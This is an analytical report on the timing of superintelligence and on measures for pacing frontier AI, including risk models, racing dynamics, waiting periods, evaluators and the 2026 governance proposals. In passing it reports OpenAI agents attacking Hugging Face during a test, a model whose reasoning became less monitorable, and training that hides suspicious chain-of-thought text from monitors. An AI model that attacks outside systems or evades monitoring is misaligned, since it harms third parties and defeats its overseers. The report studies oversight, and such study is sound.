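The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the last term becomes log *c* and wellbeing can grow without limit, but when γ is greater than 1, wellbeing can never exceed *ū*. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. Life today is then worth 6 a year, and even infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.

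| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones says both values of δ are made up. Anyone unsure whether the annual risk is 1% or 2% therefore can't tell from this model whether to run the AI for decades or not at all.

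Longer lives make much larger risks acceptable. In Jones's other model, society chooses once between adopting AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives these totals:

| What AI brings | Total welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 325 | |
| Growth of 10% a year | 342 | 4.9% |
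| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |

Infinite wealth adds little because people soon have nearly everything money can give them, but an extra year of life is worth as much as each year they already have. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a society might reasonably take a large risk for that.

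But the 29% applies to a choice between AI now and no AI ever, and giving up AI forever is a far bigger sacrifice than delaying it. Suppose the risk in the last row is 10% today. By the same formula, waiting a year is better than adopting at once if it lowers the risk to about 9.5%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had settled on local optima, and the corrected code found some cases in which a pause was best.

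### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas many people compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically.

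Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everybody, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk must be below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

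These limits again compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the acceptable risk is often much lower. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. To maximise life expectancy, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

Here *m₀* is the annual death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m₁* is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The formula and the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these results:

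| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The longest waits therefore make sense when it progresses at a moderate pace.

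Bostrom describes most of the best delays as modest, but their length depends heavily on the assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best if future years of life are not discounted, and waiting 29 years is best if they are discounted by 3%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best even with the discount.

The assumed death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It is 1 in 40, or 2.5% of people a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. With the lower rate in the formula and risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is too long, because people alive today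 will die at a higher rate as they age, but the right wait is still likely to be years. The 97% limit isn't affected, because it depends only on how long people would live in total.

A delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so giving priority to the worst off would favour launching earlier. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the poor, for whom extra consumption is worth more. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would favour launching later, because people could live long enough to see a safer launch.

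### Whose lives count

All of Bostrom's results count only the interests of people who are already alive. Extinction is therefore as bad as the deaths of about eight billion people, and the loss of later generations adds nothing. Bostrom chose this perspective deliberately and leaves the alternative for future work. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65, still calls Bostrom's push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

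Counting future people can justify a much longer wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, with the other dangers to humanity that accumulate while people wait. In this model, humanity should keep waiting while each extra year reduces the launch risk by more than those other dangers add. Suppose the launch risk is 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a successful launch removes those dangers. If only humanity's survival matters, the best wait is about 22 years, by which time the launch risk is about 0.9%. Under Bostrom's formula, with his death rate, the best choice is to launch the same system immediately.

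The 22-year figure holds only if the other dangers are small. If they came to 1% a year, the best wait would be about 16 months. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then do less good than hoped, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

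But future people's interests can also favour taking more risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever. In a version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. These figures also compare adopting AI with never adopting it. If a delay only postpones the longer lives, most future people will still have them and will be more likely to exist.

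### The less careful rival

A developer might agree that everyone should slow down but refuse to do so alone, because waiting may hand the lead to a company that takes fewer precautions. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its pledge to pause. Fudenberg and Koh also recognise that the fear of a rival pressing ahead is an obstacle to slowing down.

Whether the argument works depends on numbers that developers seldom state. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the company rushes and a 10% chance if it takes its time. But slowing down raises the chance that a rival will deploy first from 30% to 50%. Assume for now that only the first system deployed can cause a disaster.

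| Risk from the rival's system | Total risk if the careful developer rushes | Total risk if it slows down |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 32% | 35% |

Rushing is safer only if the rival's system has more than a 45% chance of causing a disaster, over twice the careful developer's own risk at full speed. If slowing down raised the rival's chance of leading only from 30% to 35%, slowing down would be safer however reckless the rival was. So the case for rushing is much weaker when the delay is short. In Gan's model of three evenly matched developers, one that fell three months behind would still have about a 29% chance of winning, down from 33%. A developer with a clear lead can use part of it for precautions and stay ahead, which Bostrom considers one of the more attractive kinds of pause. But when the paper was written, it was unclear who was ahead, and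 any lead was only a few months.

A careless rival that comes second can still release a dangerous system, so the assumption that only the first system matters is also doubtful. Coming first protects against this only if the winner can use its lead to stop the rival, persuade it to be careful, or build defences against what it releases. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to say which of these it intends to do.

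Rivals may also respond to restraint by slowing down. In Gan's main example, if one of the three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve. This result assumes that rivals are no more careless than the developer that slows down. If the prize for winning were small enough, rivals would instead respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

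Now suppose that two developers are equally careful. As in the example, each one's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it is rushed and a 10% chance if it isn't, but each developer believes the other's system has a 60% chance. Both rush, thinking they are making the world safer, and each takes the other's rushing as further evidence of recklessness. The actual risk is 20%. If both had taken their time, it would have been 10%, and neither would have fallen behind. The argument for rushing can be right for one particular developer, but when every developer in an industry claims to be more careful than the others, at least some of them must be wrong.

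### When waiting adds danger

Even without rivals, waiting can increase the risk. Gan's value of a month is negative if the extra exposure to existing systems outweighs what people learn. Gan represents a pause of *L* months with the formula

*total hazard = (h / σ) × (1 − e^(−σL)) + e^(−σL) × H*

The hazard from existing systems at the start of the pause is *h* per month, and *H* is the total hazard that more advanced systems would bring without a pause. Safety research reduces both at a rate σ. The first part of the formula is the danger during the pause, and the rest is the danger afterwards. It follows that a pause lowers the total only if

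*σ × H > h*

A pause lowers the risk only if what is learned each month removes more of the danger ahead than the month's delay adds. In the following invented cases, *H* is 0.5, which means a 39% chance of disaster if nobody pauses.

| Monthly hazard from existing systems | Monthly rate of safety learning | Chance of disaster with a 12-month pause |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0 | 43% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 39% |
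| 0.5% | 5% | 27% |
| 3% | 5% | 42% |

If people learn nothing during the pause, each extra month only prolongs their exposure to the danger from existing models. Gan finds that in this case neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow development at all. Delay can also add risk when learning continues, if stronger models would be no more dangerous than existing ones and training them adds no danger of its own. People would then live with the existing hazard for longer to prepare for one that is no worse.

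In Gan's main example, delay reduces the risk. At racing speed, one more month of delay removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard through added knowledge and adds about 2.6 through exposure. But Gan chose the rate of safety learning so that a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 40% was for a system of safety reviews, not a pause. The result therefore depends on whether a year of waiting would teach researchers that much, which Gan's model assumes and can't test.

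### Computing power during a pause

Companies can keep buying chips and building data centres during a pause in training. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so developers have four times as much after a 12-month pause. Quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research in the model, so they then advance twice as fast as they would have without the pause.

Gan's equations imply that a year's pause would shorten the takeoff that follows from 18 months to about 11, so the takeoff would end just over five months later than it would have without the pause. Safety researchers would still have more time before AI reaches each level of capability, but the extra time would shrink from 12 months at the start of the takeoff to about five at the end, when Gan assumes most of the danger occurs.

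Bostrom worries that such a sudden advance would be more dangerous than a steady one, partly because people would not have had a chance to get used to weaker systems. Gan's model leaves this out because it assumes that the danger of training depends on how much capability rises, not how quickly. If Bostrom is right, a pause is less beneficial than the model suggests, and a long pause followed by a rush could be worse than no pause. Better algorithms could also accumulate during a pause. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, a ban lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary computers, and then nobody can control who builds it.

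### Whether safety research needs newer models

How much people learn during a pause depends partly on what they can study. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can experiment on the system they are worried about and use it to help with the work. In one of his examples, that system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety research reduces it by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for another year, and 5% after that. The best plan in this example is to pause for 1.3 years before deployment, when learning is fastest. If people could skip the first five years, they should do so and still pause once the system exists.

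These rates are assumptions, and the events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. OpenAI had to train GPT-6 Astra before it could measure how much less monitorable the model was. But OpenAI and METR learned a lot from the Hugging Face incident by studying models that already existed, and they could have continued that work without a newer one. Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports building a system quickly and then waiting before deploying it widely. It also assumes that the system is safe enough to keep and study inside the company, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

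Harder-to-read reasoning could also reduce how much researchers learn from the finished system. Suppose the risk then falls by 10% a year instead of 50%. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 50%, the best wait before launch lengthens from 3.9 years to 9.4. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait shrinks from 2.6 years to 8 months, even though the risk at launch rises from 3.4% to 19%.

### Whether a pause would end

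Several replies to the case for speed depend on the delay being temporary, and Bostrom fears that it might not be. Whenever a launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, and so might their successors. They would probably not be very old or very ill, so they would have less reason to hurry than many others.

How likely this is depends on who pauses. A leading developer's voluntary pause tends to end when a competitor catches up, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. An international ban could last much longer because nobody could continue the work elsewhere. A looser ban might move development to secret programmes or to countries that refused to join, and an exemption for national security could move it to the military. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that developers should go as fast as they can.

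### What the disagreement depends on

People who favour speed and people who favour delay differ mainly on the following quantities:

| Quantity | Value that favours speed | Value that favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk from a year of waiting | Close to zero | Larger than what the year's delay adds or costs |
| Danger from systems already in use | High compared with the danger ahead | Low compared with the danger ahead |
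| Lives that earlier AI would save | Many, and soon | Few, or only after long medical trials |
| Carelessness of the likeliest rival | Far greater than one's own | Similar to one's own |
| Effect of slowing down on who leads | Large | Small |
| Growth of unused computing power during a pause | Fast | Slow |
| Chance that a pause becomes permanent | High | Low |
| Weight given to people not yet born | None | High, if the pause will end |

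Two people could agree on every fact and still want different launch dates, because how much weight to give people not yet born is a moral question. Gan and Bostrom both had to assume how much a year of waiting would reduce the risk, which is a factual question.

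## Measures that keep mistakes correctable under competition

Keeping mistakes correctable takes a developer time and money, so a rival that skips this work can pull ahead. In 2026, researchers, companies and governments proposed several measures to address this problem, all of which need someone with the power to enforce them. Some would slow every developer at once. Others would let outsiders see what a developer is doing, or preserve the ability to reverse a mistake.

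### A limit on everyone's speed

In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wanted developers to slow the improvement of their models immediately, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

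Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't deceive anyone or act as agents, so researchers would have had little to study. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a claim about how much people would learn by waiting. Much of the case for delay depends on it, but he offers no estimate that others could check.

He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the first of these is within a single company's power. Gan's model of three racing developers shows why that matters. Here is what happens when one of them cuts the share of its computing power that it spends on capability research, compared with a rule that binds all three:

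| Research share after the cut | Rivals' share if one developer cuts alone | Chance of catastrophe if one cuts alone | Chance of catastrophe if all three cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Without a cut, all three developers spend 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from a scenario. If only one developer makes the cut, it achieves 27% to 30% of what the same cut would achieve as a common rule.

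A joint promise to slow down would not solve the problem without enforcement. Once all three developers had slowed to 0.06%, another month of delay would remove only 0.25 percentage points of hazard. A racing developer will wait a month only if that removes at least 8.3 points, so each would gain by speeding up again.

Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the effects of some joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. Gan would treat an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices or output, but concedes that the model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. Amodei also expects companies to need the government's help to coordinate legally.

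### More safety research without a speed limit

A government might prefer to require every developer to do more safety research without limiting how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, developers normally spend 5% of their computing power on safety research.

| Required safety share | Capability research share chosen by racing developers | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe with a common rule on speed as well |
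|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Racing developers respond to the extra safety by going faster, because each month of haste now harms them less. Gan's equations imply that a 25% safety share would lower the risk to about 46% if developers kept their old pace, but speeding up cancels about a quarter of that improvement.

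A cut from 75% to 53.6% would still be a large gain, and a safety quota might be easier to pass into law than a speed limit. But someone would have to decide what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a developer in a race would have a strong incentive to count such work toward the quota.

### Publishing every finding

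Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the race, even if nothing limited the developers' speed. If all three developers published every discovery about capabilities as soon as they made it, none could get ahead of the others, so the prize for being first would no longer give them a reason to hurry.

Sharing findings also changes how each developer weighs the danger. When developers work separately, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the danger it adds. When they share every finding, its extra work is only a third of a common effort and brings its own arrival forward only a third as far. It then gets a third of the benefit for a third of the danger, the same proportion as under a common rule. In the model, average spending on capability research falls to the same 0.06%.

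Real publication would fall well short of this. A company that publishes after a delay keeps its head start until then. Research it keeps to itself gives it a private reason to hurry, and foreign rivals can read whatever it does publish. The model also leaves out people who would use the findings to do harm. Published discoveries, like published weights, cannot be taken back, so slowing the race this way would give up some of the reversibility that slowing it is meant to protect. Developers were moving the other way in 2026, closely guarding details of their designs and training.

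### A waiting period before AI builds AI

By the end of November, Amodei had proposed a more specific limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Pacing the frontier would mean that developers have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

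The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the first new model takes 160 days to build, each model halves the time needed for the next, and work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Waiting period | Time to build the first five models | Time to build the next five |
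|---|---:|---:|
| None | 310 days | 10 days |
| 14 days | 366 days | 80 days |
| 60 days | 550 days | 310 days |
| 90 days | 670 days | 460 days |

The wait adds the same number of days to every generation of models, so it would slow development much more if models took days to build than it does while they take months. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Staff and older models could keep working during the wait, so the delay would be shorter than the table shows.

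The wait also gives people time to study a model before it shapes its successors. If they have a 5% chance per day of finding a serious flaw, they have about a 50% chance of finding it within 14 days and a 95% chance within 60 days. Flaws are harder to find in a less transparent model, so it would need a longer wait.

Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time. It also cites a METR finding, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That speedup is far short of each model halving the development time of the next, and Amodei agrees that today's AI can't yet build a successor by itself.

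Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, which makes it a clearer case of restraint before harm than most of the year's earlier pauses. By Gan's formula, arriving six weeks after two evenly matched rivals would lower a developer's chance of winning from 33% to about 31%. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so at least one competitor was not visibly slowing down.

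A waiting period is hard to check from outside, because only someone who can see how staff are using the model can tell whether they are following the rule. A company might let a new model write code for its research tools and say that this isn't research on future models. Anthropic sensibly exempts safety work from its own rule, but what counts as safety work is no clearer here than it is for a safety quota.

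### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposes placing *embedded evaluators*, a team from an independent organisation, inside each AI company. They would have lasting access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

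Tests of a finished model can't replace access to its training. Someone who had watched a developer penalise suspicious text in the chain of thought would know not to trust the absence of such text in the finished model. Evaluators could also help sustain an agreement on how fast firms develop AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress, and an evaluator who sees an internal model on the day it is ready removes most of the time the firm could hide it.

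Six METR researchers have had this kind of access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same approach.

There is some evidence that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will not necessarily go easy on it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and it gave METR unpublished material to judge the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's report does not adequately support this claim. METR published this conclusion and still received closer access eight months later.

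A bank supervisor works for the state, which can order the bank to change its conduct. But an evaluator invited by an AI company can only object to a dangerous training run, not stop it, and the company can withdraw the invitation.

Companies also fear leaks, but some tests can be run without either side revealing its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini this way. Both sides first approved the software for the test. AVERI's questions and Gemini's weights then went, encrypted, into a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google couldn't train a model to pass because it never saw the questions, and the weights stayed hidden from AVERI.

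AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no score. The public therefore learned that such an audit is possible, but not how safe Gemini is. The method is also better for testing what a model will say than for finding out how its developer trained it.

### Measurements that developers could publish

Davies and Bearman chose their five indicators by scoring 21 candidates on how informative they were, whether a reliable method existed, whether outsiders could verify the result, and how easy and commercially acceptable reporting would be. They consulted about ten researchers, who persuaded them not to prescribe particular tests. A developer that knows the exact test can train for it, and a fixed test goes out of date. But leaving the choice of test open makes companies harder to compare, and poor comparability is already the main weakness of current disclosures.

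Davies and Bearman want developers to report the indicators every quarter or with each new model, and to state how the monitor in a test differs from the one they use in practice. Their audit found gaps at all three leading developers. Because public documents can't show whether the companies' own tests are sound, Davies and Bearman also recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation repeat the audit.

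Davies and Bearman chose the legibility of the text as their indicator of readability. It tied with a measure of how much a model writes, and they kept it because it is more direct. This leaves a gap, because most of GPT-6 Astra's decline came from writing less. A model could score well on legibility while its chain of thought shrank to a few clear sentences. The indicators for detection and uplift should reveal the loss, but not its cause.

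They also left out most measures of what *causes* poor monitorability, such as pressure on the chain of thought during training. Outsiders often can't verify these, and companies consider them very sensitive. They did include one cause, the model's architecture, which they added to the first indicator along with access to the raw chain of thought. They would limit both to qualified outsiders.

According to Davies and Bearman, Greenblatt and two colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a more exact measure of that cause, called *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and they want developers to disclose it. The measure counts loops and extra layers the same way, so a developer couldn't get around a limit on depth by replacing one with the other. It could also make OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling more useful,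 because OpenAI hadn't said how far monitoring would have to degrade before it did so. A published limit on depth and a minimum score for OpenAI's monitors would let an evaluator tell when the company had reached that point.

Disclosure gives regulators and rivals specific results to respond to, although it can't stop a developer from releasing a model that scores badly, as OpenAI did with Astra.

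In Europe, signatories of the code of practice must already give the AI Office a report on each model. TNW notes that it covers the developer's evaluations, its safeguards and any outside evaluators' findings. The accompanying sample inputs and outputs would show an official what the model answered, but would reveal less about how it reached those answers as models write down less of their reasoning. A report due only when a model reaches the market also comes too late for some of the harms of 2026, such as the Hugging Face attack, because the research model behind most of it was never going to be released on the market.

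### Keeping a way back

A developer can limit how much depends on a new model until people understand it better. Under staged access, staff or a few trusted customers use the model first, and the developer admits others only after a period without serious problems. This works because the developer can withdraw a closed-weight model and a small group can reveal some flaws with much less harm than a wide release would cause. It works less well for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system or when many copies of it interact.

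Anthropic was using staged access in late 2026. It had delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones until it got better at detecting misuse. Elon Musk similarly said in response to Amodei's first essay that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, though he thought research was unlikely to slow down.

Withholding models from release without slowing research would protect customers but leave other dangers in place. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before release was being considered. Withholding models would also leave rivals knowing less about what a company has built, which would make it more tempting to race in secret. Staged access therefore requires evaluators with access to unreleased models.

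Every form of staged access fails if somebody steals the weights. Anthropic used the delay to its next model partly to improve security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious they were, but it suggests that even a company with a detailed security policy had a lot of work left. A thief would also catch up without doing the research, which would undermine any agreement on the pace of development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

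These measures help the developer reverse mistakes. The hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI need their own safeguards, such as staff who can still do the work, records that people can read, and regular practice with the system switched off. Competition discourages these safeguards, because an organisation that pays to maintain skills it rarely uses has higher costs than one that doesn't. A regulator could require them of every organisation, much as hospitals must keep emergency generators. But neither Amodei's five elements nor the accord that AI companies signed at the White House covers the institutions that use AI, although their dependence on it could make a mistake permanent even if the developer does everything right.

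### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and railways have long needed safety cases. The burden of proof lies with the company, so it can't deploy a system if nobody knows whether the system is dangerous.

In the scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate the risk from each developer and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project judged that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. This is the only available figure for the effect of safety cases on frontier AI, and it isn't based on a trial of such a system. Amodei's outline would similarly require developers to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe.

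Requiring a safety case would make opacity a disadvantage in the race. Today a developer may gain speed by letting its model reason in ways people can't read, while everyone shares the added danger. If the developer had to prove that the model was safe, unreadable reasoning would leave it with less evidence, and it might not get permission to proceed. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have suggested a rule of this kind, under which developers that move away from written reasoning must show that monitoring hasn't become less effective.

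It is hard to write a safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI could measure Astra's monitorability only after training it. A case written before training would have to rest on predictions from smaller models, so it should commit the developer to tests during training and specify which results would make it stop. Assessors can also be wrong or too lenient. METR's review of Anthropic's argument shows that a competent outsider can find a safety case inadequate, but nothing obliged Anthropic to act on the review.

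### Who can enforce a limit

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal monitoring of what its models can do and how well aligned they are;
2. a team inside the company that checks whether the monitoring works;
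3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and it has no provisions on speed. In Gan's model, the race would therefore stay as fast as before, because each developer would still gain as much by being early. Better audits could lower the danger at a given speed, up to roughly the limit that the safety quota shows. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. That would make them binding but still wouldn't limit the race's speed.

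The European Union has more power over individual models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, order a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of that size would matter even to the largest developers, but a recall would work only for closed-weight models. The Act also can't serve as a common rule on pace, because it regulates each model's risks rather than the speed of the industry.

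American law set no such limit when Amodei published his second essay. Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Punto Informatico considers a law more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but Trump can veto it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

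That objection is about China. A rule that binds only American companies treats them all alike, but it is still unilateral restraint by the United States and has the same weaknesses as restraint by one developer. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a long delay would use it up. He wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which slow China's developers whether or not they agree. These controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. China's *Global Times* described his plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

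The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks. The channel could help one country learn sooner that a dangerous system has escaped in the other. But it wouldn't show how advanced either side's unreleased models are, which each would need to know before trusting the other to slow down.

### Whether such rules protect incumbents

Critics suggest more simply that an industry's leaders may ask for limits on it out of self-interest. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when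 Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

A company's argument can be right whatever its motive, but the motive is a good reason to look at who would pay for each rule. Suppose that audits and evaluators cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $20 billion annual budget but 20% of a $100 million one, so fixed costs like these favour incumbents. Exempting companies far from the frontier would spare most start-ups, though any that later came close would face the full cost just as they began to compete.

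If a rule slows every developer by the same amount, the order in which they arrive stays the same, so whoever leads when the rule begins is likely to keep its lead. Critics are right that this kind of rule favors incumbents, but a rule doesn't have to bind everyone equally. In the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing during the pause, so this is a poor way to protect an incumbent. A waiting period for new frontier models also mainly affects the developer with the most advanced model.

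Safety and competition conflict here, and well-drafted rules won't fully resolve that. In Gan's main example, two racing developers are less dangerous than three, so a rule that kept a third one out could reduce the risk while also raising prices and concentrating power. Gan's calculation leaves out customers, so it can't be used to judge whether the lower risk would justify those harms.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator that can block any model could favour the government's friends or punish its critics. This is a better argument for limiting the regulator's powers than for giving it none. A law could restrict the regulator to delays of a fixed length, require it to publish its reasons, and let companies appeal to a court. People can correct an unjustified 90-day delay afterwards, except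 for what is lost during the wait.
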